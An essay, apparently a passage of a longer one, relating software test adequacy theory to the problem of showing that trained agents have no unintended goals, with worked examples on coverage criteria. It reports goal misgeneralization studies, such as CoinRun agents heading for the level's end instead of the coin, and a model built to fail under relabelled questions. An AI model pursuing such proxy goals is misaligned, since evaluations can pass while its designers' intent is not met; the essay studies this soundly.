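# Test adequacy theory and the limits of testing for unintended goals in trained agents

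## Tests, specifications and learned goals

Test adequacy theory is the study, within software engineering, of when a finite set of passed tests justifies the claim that a program is correct. Almost any useful program accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers try some of them and infer how the program will behave on the rest. Computer scientists have studied that inference since the 1970s. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Developers of AI systems now make a similar inference. They train an agent, run it through a set of evaluations, and want to conclude that it does not pursue any unintended goal. Whether test adequacy theory supports that conclusion depends on how "test", "specification" and "goal" are defined.

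### The parts of a test

A program here is anything that turns inputs into outputs, and its input domain is the set of all inputs it accepts. A specification states, independently of the program, which outputs are right for which inputs. For example, a small program might receive a year and answer "leap" or "common". Its specification is the calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A programmer who forgot about centuries might write three statements: check whether the year is divisible by 4, answer "leap" if it is, and answer "common" if it is not.

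A test case is one input on which the tester runs the program, and a test set is a set of test cases. The oracle is whatever determines whether each output is right. It can be a formula, a second program or a person who looks up the answer.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of research, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in the software, in this case the missing century rule. An error is a defect in an output, such as the answer "leap" for 1900. A failure is a run of the program that produces an error. The distinction matters because a fault can remain in a program for a long time without causing a failure. The short rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester who ran all 199 of them would see no failures.

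### When to stop testing

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether, or how far, a test set is thorough enough. Zhu and colleagues write it as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t, where t can be any subset of the input domain. They give it two forms. As a stopping rule, C returns true or false, and true means that t is adequate for testing p against s, so the tester can stop. As a measurement, C returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more adequate testing.

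Stopping rules and measurements can each be converted into the other. A stopping rule is a measurement that takes only the values 0 and 1. Given a threshold r, a measurement M defines a stopping rule M<sub>r</sub>, where M<sub>r</sub>(p, s, t) is true exactly when M(p, s, t) ≥ r.

The simplest criterion in common use is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. On the leap-year program, a test set containing only 2024 executes two of the three statements and scores about 0.67. Adding 2023 raises the score to 1, which satisfies the stopping rule when the threshold is 1. Both tests pass, but the program still incorrectly treats 1900 as a leap year.

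The adequacy score measures the tests and, as Zhu and colleagues point out, does not depend on the results of checking the program's outputs, which is the oracle's role. Testers hope that a high score, combined with outputs that all pass the oracle's check, supports a conclusion about inputs nobody tried. How much support this gives was an open question when the survey appeared, and Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of the software that passes it "remains unclear".

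The program p is one of the arguments of C because many criteria, such as statement coverage, refer to the program's text. These criteria presuppose that somebody wrote the text and that its parts correspond to something in the program's behaviour.

### Where a trained agent's behaviour comes from

*Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), notes that a machine-learning system gets its decision logic from training. Most of the 144 papers it covers tested systems that learn from labelled examples, and only one tested reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for the agents discussed below.

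In reinforcement learning, a system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers write the reward function, the training environment and the learning algorithm. The algorithm runs the network repeatedly, adjusting the parameters slightly to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and training stops once the reward is high. Nobody writes the resulting policy. The closest thing to its source code is the list of parameters, and a person can learn very little from reading it.

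Training can be viewed as selection. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters, and a score for how well each function does on the training data. Two settings can both score well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

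In their toy example, an assistant that books flights for a user, Alice, looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night flying that reproduce her past choices. Alice's actual weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce her past choices equally well, because a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain those choices. This second set describes someone who enjoys expensive night flights. An assistant that learns it matches all of Alice's past bookings but, on the next search, books the flight she would like least.

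### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration of this with a trained agent. It used CoinRun, a simple platform video game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and became good at the game. The experimenters then placed the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

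Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Across 50,000 levels with the coin moved, their standard agent collected it in 59.13%, while a policy that only cycled at random through rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (They were promoting a proprietary remedy, but these figures are for the agent without it.) Shah and colleagues ran a neater check in their own replication by making the coin invisible. Average reward over 1,000 episodes hardly changed, so the agent was mostly bumping into coins that lay on its route. The original experiment leaves a little more doubt about whether the agents ignored the coin, because they missed it somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have.

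Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment to find out what the agents were pursuing, because "move right" and "go to the end wall" both fitted all the behaviour seen so far. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. Oddly, the agent's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, so the critic and the part of the agent that chose actions had learned different proxies for the coin.

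Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise something other than the reward its designers chose. They call the designers' reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. Such a behavioural objective is a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. An agent that stops acting competently in the new situation shows a capability failure instead. Shah and colleagues tighten the definition by requiring that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

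Langosco and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure without relying on an observer's impression by comparing two explanations of an observed path τ. Either it came from an agent maximising some reward, which gives the path a probability p<sub>agt</sub>(τ), or it came from a "device", a policy with no particular aim, which gives it p<sub>dev</sub>(τ). The policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if reward is low and p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) exceeds p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average. This worked well on artificial paths in a small grid world. The probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for one that mostly wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so attributing goals to agents of practical interest still depends on judgement and on experiments like the one with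 the wall.

In testing terms, the CoinRun agent is a program with a clear specification (reach the coin) and an oracle that is always right (the game's own score). A tester could have run it on many thousands of fresh levels from the training generator and seen almost no failures, because the coin was at the end of every level. Similarly, a leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. The fix was easy once somebody knew to vary the coin's position, since placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

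The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary reward maximisation can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal when situations that separate that goal from the intended one are rare enough in training. They also found that training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave 108 maze agents a choice between two objects in each of 276 unfamiliar environments. A simple ranking predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, and preferences from an early stage of training persisted through a later one.

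### Three different claims

The claim under examination is "this agent has no unintended goal". An unintended goal is an outcome that a trained agent competently pursues but its designers did not intend. A means to the intended goal does not count. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests, so picking up keys was a means to the intended goal. After training in levels where keys were scarce, the agent was placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys had no use, so collecting keys had become a goal in itself.

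The claim also has to cover situations nobody tested. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible shift in its environment, including shifts that never occurred in training. If Σ is the set of situations such an agent could meet, the claim is that there is no situation in Σ where the agent competently pursues an outcome its designers did not intend, including outcomes nobody has thought of. The claim is incomplete until somebody says what Σ contains and what the designers intended, and designers have seldom written their intentions down as a specification.

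A goal can be defined more or less strictly. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they allow several goals to fit the same behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a language-model agent in a grid world and argue that behaviour alone does not characterise how an agent represents and pursues its objectives, so evaluators must also examine its internal representations. The behavioural definition is easier for a tester to satisfy, but even it concerns behaviour well beyond any finite set of tests.

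The much smaller claim that "this agent behaved well on these tests" means that for every input x in the test set t, the oracle accepted the agent's output on x. If the oracle is sound, we can verify this from a complete log. We can't infer anything from it about other inputs without a further assumption connecting them to the tested ones, and that connection can fail even between inputs that look almost the same. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model deliberately built to fail this way. Further training on questions with one label cut its accuracy on the identical questions under another label from 0.40 to 0.

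The claim that a system's failure rate in use is below a stated figure is probabilistic and covers more than the tested inputs. It means that an input drawn from the system's operational profile, the probability distribution Q of the inputs it meets in use, leads to a failure with probability below some bound θ. Zhu and colleagues distinguish such a reliability figure from the confidence one may have in it, so a full statement of the claim includes the figure, the confidence and the profile.

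A low failure rate and the absence of an unintended goal are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Suppose a CoinRun agent has learned to reach the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin, and is deployed where the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 10,000. Its proxy goal can then cause a failure in at most 0.01% of levels, so a tester could truthfully certify a very low failure rate for an agent whose goal has nothing to do with coins. Conversely, when Shah and colleagues turned the view of an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That agent fails almost every time, but its behaviour gives no evidence of an unintended goal.

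A failure rate also does not measure how bad each failure is. The same agent had learned the order of the spheres by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent competently followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and accumulated negative reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

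## When passing tests would prove a program correct

At a NATO software engineering conference in Rome in October 1969, Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The remark, usually dated to 1972, was his only contribution to a short exchange on testing recorded in the conference report. In the same exchange, Tony Hoare suggested that the role of testing, in theory, is to establish the base cases of an inductive proof. The programmer checks a few inputs, and a proof then shows that a program that works on those works on all of them. Alan Perlis thought that a number of well-studied test cases would be enough and that the real problem was to find the right ones.

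Hoare and Perlis had both suggested that a few tests could be enough if something else connected them to the remaining inputs. Much of the theory of the next decade concerns what that connection could be.

### Dijkstra's argument

The reasoning behind the remark comes from Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could become convinced that the circuit was correct. Each factor has 2<sup>27</sup> possible values, so there are 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, or about 18 million billion. That number is finite, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra repeated the calculation in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, with a rate of 2<sup>14</sup> multiplications per second, which gives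 a total of 2<sup>40</sup> seconds, or about 35,000 years (he rounded it to 30,000).

The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra argued that all of them must still be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will have to perform, and programmers should not need to know. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" is reasoning about products in general, which is legitimate only if the multiplier is right for every pair. Large programs make the standard even stricter, because a program with N components, each correct with probability p, is correct with a probability of roughly p<sup>N</sup>. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is only about 37%.

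A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs, can only try a sample of multiplications, which may leave whole classes of critical cases untested. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible as long as the mechanism remains a black box, so the tester has to consider its internal structure. His famous sentence is a corollary of this argument. People who quote it by itself usually leave out the black-box condition, which makes the claim sound stronger than the argument for it.

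In a later talk, *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, Dijkstra described the alternative. The programmer studies the program's structure until convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Dijkstra hoped that careful program design could eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero.

Suppose a program decides whether a year is a leap year, and its text shows that it checks whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400 and does not otherwise use it. The program's answer, like the calendar rule's, can then depend only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400. A tester who has read the text can run the program on 400 consecutive years and, if all the answers are right, conclude that it is right for every year. The tester needs the text to draw this conclusion, because the 400 passes alone don't rule out a wrong answer for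 the 401st year.

At the Rome meeting, Peter Lucas also described a real error in the way a compiler for the language PL/I allocated storage. The compiler's writers and the product tests had both missed it, but a formal proof exercise revealed it. When another participant asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas replied that nobody knows, and that this was the point.

### Domains small enough to try everything

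Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists several exceptions to Dijkstra's principle. If a function accepts only a few inputs, a tester can try them all. If it accepts infinitely many but its users care about a limited range, such as dates within 10,000 years of today, the tester can try everything in that range. Tests can also complete a proof, as in the leap-year example, where reading the program reduces infinitely many years to 400 cases.

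Exhaustive testing assumes that the program will do the same thing each time it receives the same input. A program that makes random choices, or reads a file that other programs can change, might pass on every input today and fail on one of them tomorrow. For such a program, the input has to include any random numbers and file contents it uses, and the domain may no longer be small.

Today's processors could test Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively. One that does a billion multiplications per second would finish his 2<sup>54</sup> cases in about 208 days, and a thousand of them would need about five hours, not counting the time to check the answers. But each bit added to both factors quadruples the number of cases. Present-day processors multiply 64-bit numbers, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, and a million processors working at the same speed would need about 10<sup>16</sup> years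 to try them all.

### The reply of Goodenough and Gerhart

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) argued in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors, and proved a theorem to support this. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) sets out their definitions in logical notation.

Fix a program and a specification, and let D be the program's input domain. For an input d in D, OK(d) means that the program's output on d is right. The program is correct if OK(d) holds for every d in D. A test set T is a subset of D, and T is successful if OK(t) holds for every t in T. Since the program and specification are fixed, an adequacy criterion C simply divides test sets into those that meet it and those that do not, and C(T) means that T meets it. A criterion can have two properties:

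- C is **reliable** if, for any test sets T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> with C(T<sub>1</sub>) and C(T<sub>2</sub>), T<sub>1</sub> is successful exactly when T<sub>2</sub> is.
- C is **valid** if, whenever OK(d) is false for some d in D, there is a test set T such that C(T) holds and T is not successful.

Reliability means that it makes no difference which adequate test set the tester chooses. Engineers also use "reliability" to mean a low failure rate, which is a different property. Validity means that if the program is wrong anywhere, at least one adequate test set exposes an error. That test set does not have to contain the particular input d, because any failure shows that the program is incorrect. Some teachers use other names for these properties, such as "consistent" and "complete" in a University of Washington course slide, *Consistent and complete*.

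The fundamental theorem of testing is then:

> If C is reliable and valid, and some test set T meets C and is successful, then the program is correct.

To prove it, suppose the program is wrong on some input. Because C is valid, there is a test set T′ that meets C and fails. T also meets C, so by reliability T and T′ must have the same result. But T succeeded and T′ failed, which is a contradiction. Therefore the program is correct on every input.

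The proof sets no minimum size for T, so in principle one test case could establish that a program is correct on infinitely many inputs. This is compatible with Dijkstra's claim, which was about black boxes, because a tester cannot learn from a black box that a criterion is reliable and valid. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the practical value of their theorem depends on being able to show when a test is reliable. They also gave examples showing that executing every statement, or even every path through a program, is not usually enough to show this.

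Bougé describes testing in this framework as a special kind of proof with two parts. The first is proving that the criterion has both properties and that the test set meets it. The second is running the tests, which is the only mechanical part.

### Squaring instead of doubling

A small example shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. A program is supposed to double an integer x, but the programmer has mistakenly written one that computes x². Since x² equals 2x only at 0 and 2, the program is right on those two inputs and wrong on all others. *Verifica 2A*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara, compares three criteria for choosing the tests. Every test set here contains at least one number.

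The criterion "choose from {0, 2}" allows the test sets {0}, {2} and {0, 2}. The program passes all three, so the criterion is reliable. But it is not valid, because the program is wrong and none of these test sets reveals the error.

The criterion "Choose from {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}" is valid because the test set {0, 4} meets it and exposes the fault (the program returns 16 for 4 instead of 8). It is not reliable, because {0, 2} also meets it and the program returns correct answers for both inputs. Of the 31 non-empty test sets, 28 expose the fault, so a tester would probably find it.

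The criterion "include at least one number that is 3 or greater" is both reliable and valid. The program is wrong on every such number, so it fails every test set that meets the criterion.

Suppose the programmer repairs the program, but the new version still returns 1 when the input is 1. It correctly returns 2x for every other input. The tester applies the same criterion as before and picks the test set {3}. The program returns 6, the test passes, and the tester concludes from the fundamental theorem that the program is correct. That conclusion is wrong because the criterion is no longer reliable. The test set {1, 3} also meets the criterion, but the program fails it on input 1.

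| Criterion | Program that computes x² | Program wrong only at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from {0, 2} | Reliable, not valid | Reliable, not valid |
| Choose from {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | Valid, not reliable | Valid, not reliable |
| Include some number of at least 3 | Reliable and valid | Valid, not reliable |

The tester used the same procedure, specification and criterion both times. A criterion's reliability and validity depend on the program's faults, so repairing one fault can make the criterion unreliable or invalid, and passing its tests would then no longer prove the program correct.

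Another edition of the slides, also called *Verifica 2A*, has a slightly more realistic example, a program that sorts a list of numbers correctly only if the list's length is a power of 2. One possible criterion is that either all the lists in a test set have such a length or none do. This criterion is valid because lists of 3, 5 and 7 numbers meet it and make the program fail. But lists of 2, 4 and 8 numbers also meet it, and a tester who picks those will see the program pass every test.

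### One criterion for every program

A criterion that does not refer to the program can be reliable and valid for every program, and so spare testers from worrying about which faults a program has, only if it requires exhaustive testing. For any input d, there could be a program that is wrong only at d. Because the criterion is valid for this program, some adequate test set fails, and because it is reliable, they all do. A test set can fail on this program only if it contains d, so every adequate test set contains d. Since d could be any input, every adequate test set must contain the whole domain.

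A criterion that refers to the program can do better, at least in theory. For any program, there is a small test set that the program passes only if it is correct. If the program is wrong on some input, a test set containing just that input works. If the program is correct, any test set works. The difficulty is finding such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and specification and return a finite test set such that passing every test guarantees the program is correct. Zhu and colleagues cite his result as the reason the two requirements are not practically applicable. One way to prove Howden's result uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

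For any program M and input, we can construct a second program, P, that takes a whole number n, runs M on that input for up to n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. P always finishes. If the specification requires P to return 0 for every n, then P is correct exactly when M never stops on that input.

Suppose that Howden's forbidden algorithm existed. We could give it P and the specification, receive a finite test set, and run P on it. If any test returned 1, M stops. If they all returned 0, then P would be correct, so M never stops. Either way we would have determined whether M stops, and since M was arbitrary, we would have solved the halting problem. Therefore the algorithm does not exist. (Rice's theorem extends this kind of impossibility to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.)

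Howden's result rules out a universal method for finding finite test sets that prove a program correct. Such test sets could still exist for restricted classes of programs or faults, and a person could still find one for a particular program. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then turned from seeking ideal criteria to seeking practical approximations.

Bougé kept the logical approach and weakened the requirements. He replaced the single test set with a sequence of them, each at least as powerful as the one before, and required only that every possible error be caught somewhere in the sequence. For a program that accepts integers, the nth test set could contain all the integers from −n to n. If the program is wrong only at 1, it will fail every test set from n = 1 onwards. If it is wrong only at one trillion, it will pass every test set until n reaches one trillion. Dijkstra's asymmetry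 therefore remains, because any error will be found eventually but the tester can never stop and conclude that there are none.

### What the tester already has to know

Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand criticised the two properties on different grounds in 1980. They observed, as Zhu and colleagues report, that for any given program every criterion is reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid for some program, then the program is wrong somewhere, but no adequate test set fails. All adequate test sets therefore have the same result, so the criterion is reliable.

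Having just one of the two properties therefore does not make a criterion good, since even a careless one, such as "choose from {0, 2}", has one automatically. If the program is correct, every criterion has both, because no test set can fail.

If a program is wrong, a valid criterion has at least one adequate test set that fails. If the criterion is also reliable, every adequate test set fails. So a criterion is both reliable and valid for a program exactly when the program is correct or every adequate test set fails. Once the tester has run an adequate test set that succeeds, the second possibility is ruled out, and the criterion is reliable and valid for the program exactly when the program is correct. The tester therefore cannot establish either fact without also establishing the other.

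The theorem therefore helps only someone who has separate grounds for believing that if the program were wrong, it would fail every adequate test set. Those grounds have to come from knowing how the program could be wrong. If the squaring program's tester knew that the only possible mistake was to square instead of double, a single test at 3 would be conclusive. If another possible mistake affected only the input 1, the tester could use the criterion "include the number 1", which is reliable and valid for both faulty versions. Each further possible fault may require another test.

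A criterion can be reliable and valid for every program and still be useless. One example is the criterion "include an input on which the program fails". If the program is wrong, every adequate test set fails, as required. If the program is correct, no test set meets the criterion, so the tester can never obtain the successful adequate test set needed to apply the theorem.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed stating the necessary knowledge more directly, by dividing the input domain into "revealing subdomains". If the program is wrong on one input in a revealing subdomain, it is wrong on all of them. One test in each subdomain is then sufficient, because a program that is right on one input is right on the whole subdomain. Bougé calls the assumption that a subdomain behaves this way a uniformity hypothesis. It lets a tester draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs from finitely many tests,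 and he stresses that testers must make some such hypothesis before testing.

The leap-year rule suggests four subdomains: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. The program that omits the century rule gets every year in the third subdomain wrong and every other year right. The four subdomains are therefore revealing for that program, and one test from each, such as 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, is enough to expose the fault.

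But suppose another programmer implements the calendar rule correctly and then adds a special case with a typing error, so that the program returns "common" for 2032. The program still passes all four tests. The subdomain of years divisible by 4 but not by 100 is not revealing for this program, because it gets 2032 wrong and 2024 right. The tester could put 2032 in its own subdomain, but would have no reason to do so unless they had seen or suspected the special case.

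The same is true of the squaring program. Its two revealing subdomains are {0, 2} and everything else, and a tester has to solve x² = 2x to find them. Anyone who can write that equation already knows what the program does and doesn't need to test it.

Bougé concludes that because testers do not know exactly which program they have, they should describe the set of programs it might be and judge a criterion by how it performs on the whole set. The claim that a criterion is reliable and valid then comes with a stated assumption about possible faults, which others can examine and dispute.

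### The theorem applied to a trained agent

The proof of the fundamental theorem does not depend on how the program was made. As Bougé notes, the definitions concern only the behaviour of the thing under test, not its internal structure. We can therefore replace the program with an agent's policy, and D with the set Σ of situations the agent could meet. OK(d) then means that, in situation d, the agent does not competently pursue an outcome its designers did not intend. If a criterion is reliable and valid for that agent, and one adequate test set succeeds, then the agent has no unintended goal in any situation in Σ.

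In a small enough world, a tester can prove a program correct by trying every case. An agent without memory or random choices that walks around a ten-by-ten grid, with one coin on a different square, can start in only 9,900 arrangements. A computer could run all of them in a short time, so Dijkstra's principle that testing cannot show the absence of bugs would not apply. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs that are just ten fragments long. These are too many to try, so the tester needs a criterion for which tests are enough, and has to justify it.

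OK(d) is also hard to specify. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, argued that some broad requirements can be exact even while others remain open. He was replying to programmers who objected that nobody can prove a program correct when its requirements are incomplete, and he said they were confusing "exact" with "complete". A developer might specify exactly that an agent never sends files outside the company's network, and the theorem would apply to that requirement. The absence of unintended goals is harder to specify exactly, because it excludes outcomes that nobody has listed. Wayne makes the related point that a proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. He noticed a mistake in one of his own specifications only while checking his article for errors.

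The criterion is a problem even when OK(d) is simple. Suppose OK(d) just means that the CoinRun agent collects the coin in level d. For the agents that had learned to run to the end of the level, the criterion "choose levels from the training generator" resembles "choose from {0, 2}", because nearly every test set that meets it succeeds.

The criterion "include a level in which the coin has been moved" is valid for such an agent but not reliable. The standard agent in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, so a test set with one such level, picked at random, would usually succeed. With ten levels picked independently, the probability that the agent collects every coin falls to about 0.5%. This test is much better, but only statistically, because some adequate test sets still succeed.

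A criterion that requires a test on a level where the coin lies off the agent's route to the end wall would be reliable and valid for that agent. But a tester would think of it only after suspecting that the agent was heading for the wall. The experimenters had good reason to suspect this, because they had placed the coin next to the wall in every training level.

For ordinary programs, knowledge of the possible faults comes largely from the program's text and from experience of the mistakes programmers make. Dijkstra wanted to make this knowledge easier to obtain by restricting programmers to "intellectually manageable programs", which people can understand without excessive reasoning. Ordinary training has no comparable restriction, and inspecting every parameter does not by itself show that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

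Without such an argument, evaluators might group situations that look alike to them and test a few from each group, which assumes that the groups are revealing subdomains. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model to fail on identical questions under another label, so even a group as narrow as "the same question, whatever its label" was not a revealing subdomain. Because they built the model to fail, it does not establish how often ordinary training produces such a split, but an evaluator who relies on a grouping needs some reason to think that no such split has occurred.

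Further training can also invalidate what evaluators have learned about an agent. If an agent fails a test and its developers train it again, they produce a new policy, much as the repaired doubling program was a new program. Suppose developers retrain the CoinRun agent with some of the coins moved, and it then succeeds when tested again on the levels with moved coins. That would be good evidence that it no longer ignores the coin. But the criterion that exposed the old agent's proxy goal might be unreliable for the new one, just as "include some number of at least 3" became unreliable once the only remaining error was at 1.

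## Coverage of code and coverage of neural networks

No general method can find test sets that prove a program correct, so testers usually require only that the tests run every part of the program at least once. A test cannot find a fault in code it never runs. Criteria of this kind are called structural because they count elements of the program's structure, such as statements. Since 2017, researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks, counting neurons instead of statements.

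### Structural criteria on one function

Suppose a courier charges £5 for a parcel and adds £10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg or has to travel more than 100 km. Members pay half the total. A programmer writes:

```
function charge(weight, distance, member)
    fee = 5
    if weight > 20 or distance > 100
        fee = fee + 10
    if member
        fee = fee / 2
    return fee
```

The two "if" lines are decisions. The first has two conditions, one on weight and one on distance, and the second has one. A branch is one outcome of a decision, and a path is a complete route through the function. The following five tests are enough to compare most of the criteria.

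| Test | Weight | Distance | Member | Correct fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 kg | 10 km | yes | £7.50 |
| B | 10 kg | 10 km | no | £5 |
| C | 10 kg | 200 km | no | £15 |
| D | 30 kg | 10 km | no | £15 |
| E | 10 kg | 10 km | yes | £2.50 |

Statement coverage needs only test A, because both decisions come out true and every line runs. Branch coverage also requires each decision to come out false at least once, so it needs a second test, such as B. The second test can catch a bug that the first misses. Suppose the programmer had forgotten to set the fee to £5 at the start and had written "fee = 15" for heavy or distant parcels. Test A would still return £7.50, but in test B the function would have no fee to return.

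Condition coverage requires each condition to be true in some test and false in another. Tests A and C achieve this if the program always evaluates both halves of the "or" (some languages skip the second half when the first is true). But the first decision is true in both tests, so condition coverage does not guarantee branch coverage.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) fixes this by requiring the tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. Tests A and B show this for weight, because the distance is the same in both and the first decision changes from true to false. B and C do the same for distance, and A and B also cover both outcomes for membership. MC/DC therefore needs three tests here. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1. Multiple condition coverage requires every combination of truth values within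 a decision, which can mean 2<sup>n</sup> tests. The courier's function would need a fourth test, with a parcel that is both heavy and distant.

Path coverage requires a test for every route through the function. The function has two decisions and so four paths, which tests A, B, D and E follow. The number of paths doubles with each further decision of this kind, and a program with 20 of them has more than a million. A program with loops can have infinitely many.

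In *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, Rapps and Weyuker (1985) proposed a way to choose among the paths. They argued that a tester has no reason to believe a computation is correct if no test has used its result. In their terms, a definition is a place where a variable receives a value, and a use is a place where the program reads it. Their "all-uses" criterion requires the tests to follow a path from every definition to every use it can reach without the variable being redefined on the way.

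In the courier's function, the initial £5 can reach the addition, the halving and the return line. The sum after the surcharge can reach the halving and the return line, and the halved fee can reach only the return line. Covering all of these requires tests A, B, D and E, the same four as path coverage. Adding a third decision, about gift wrapping, that did not involve the fee would create eight paths, but four tests could still satisfy all-uses.

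In Zhu and colleagues' terms, one criterion subsumes another if every test set that meets the first also meets the second. If the tests can exercise every element, path coverage subsumes all-uses, which subsumes branch coverage, which subsumes statement coverage. Multiple condition coverage subsumes MC/DC, which also subsumes branch coverage. But neither path coverage nor MC/DC subsumes the other. Tests A, B, D and E follow every path, but the distance is always 10 km, so all four would pass even if the programmer had typed 1,000 km instead of 100 km. Test C would expose the mistake. Conversely, A, B and C satisfy MC/DC without trying a light, local parcel from a member.

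Subsumption also does not mean that the stronger criterion finds more faults. Suppose the programmer had typed "weight >= 20" instead of "weight > 20". A single test with a member's 20 kg parcel going 10 km runs every statement and exposes the error, because the function returns £7.50 instead of £2.50. Tests A, B, D and E run every path but miss the error, since all four pass.

### A rule the programmer forgot

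Now suppose the courier's terms also exclude parcels heavier than 50 kg, and the programmer forgot this rule. The function quotes £15 for a non-member's 60 kg parcel. Tests A to E still pass. If the tester adds a 30 kg parcel travelling 200 km, the tests score 100% on every criterion described above.

No structural criterion can require a test of the missing rule, because the program contains no statement, branch or condition that corresponds to it. A tester might happen to choose 60 kg instead of 30 kg for test A and discover the fault, but either weight satisfies the criteria equally well. In the terms of the previous section, inputs that follow the same path do not form a revealing subdomain. Rapps and Weyuker say this is why running every path does not guarantee finding every error.

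One remedy is a specification-based criterion, whose elements come from the requirements instead of the program. If the courier's terms list four rules, the tester has to test all four, including the one about 50 kg, but the criterion doesn't require a test for a rule that nobody wrote down.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

Even an imperfect criterion could be useful if test sets with higher coverage usually found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They drew random subsets of the tests written by each system's developers, with 1,000 subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on), for a total of 31,000 test suites.

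They judged each suite by how many mutants (copies of the program with one small planted fault) it detected, and used Kendall's τ to compare that count with the suite's coverage. This statistic is the share of pairs of suites that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8, for example, means that the measures agree on about 90% of pairs.

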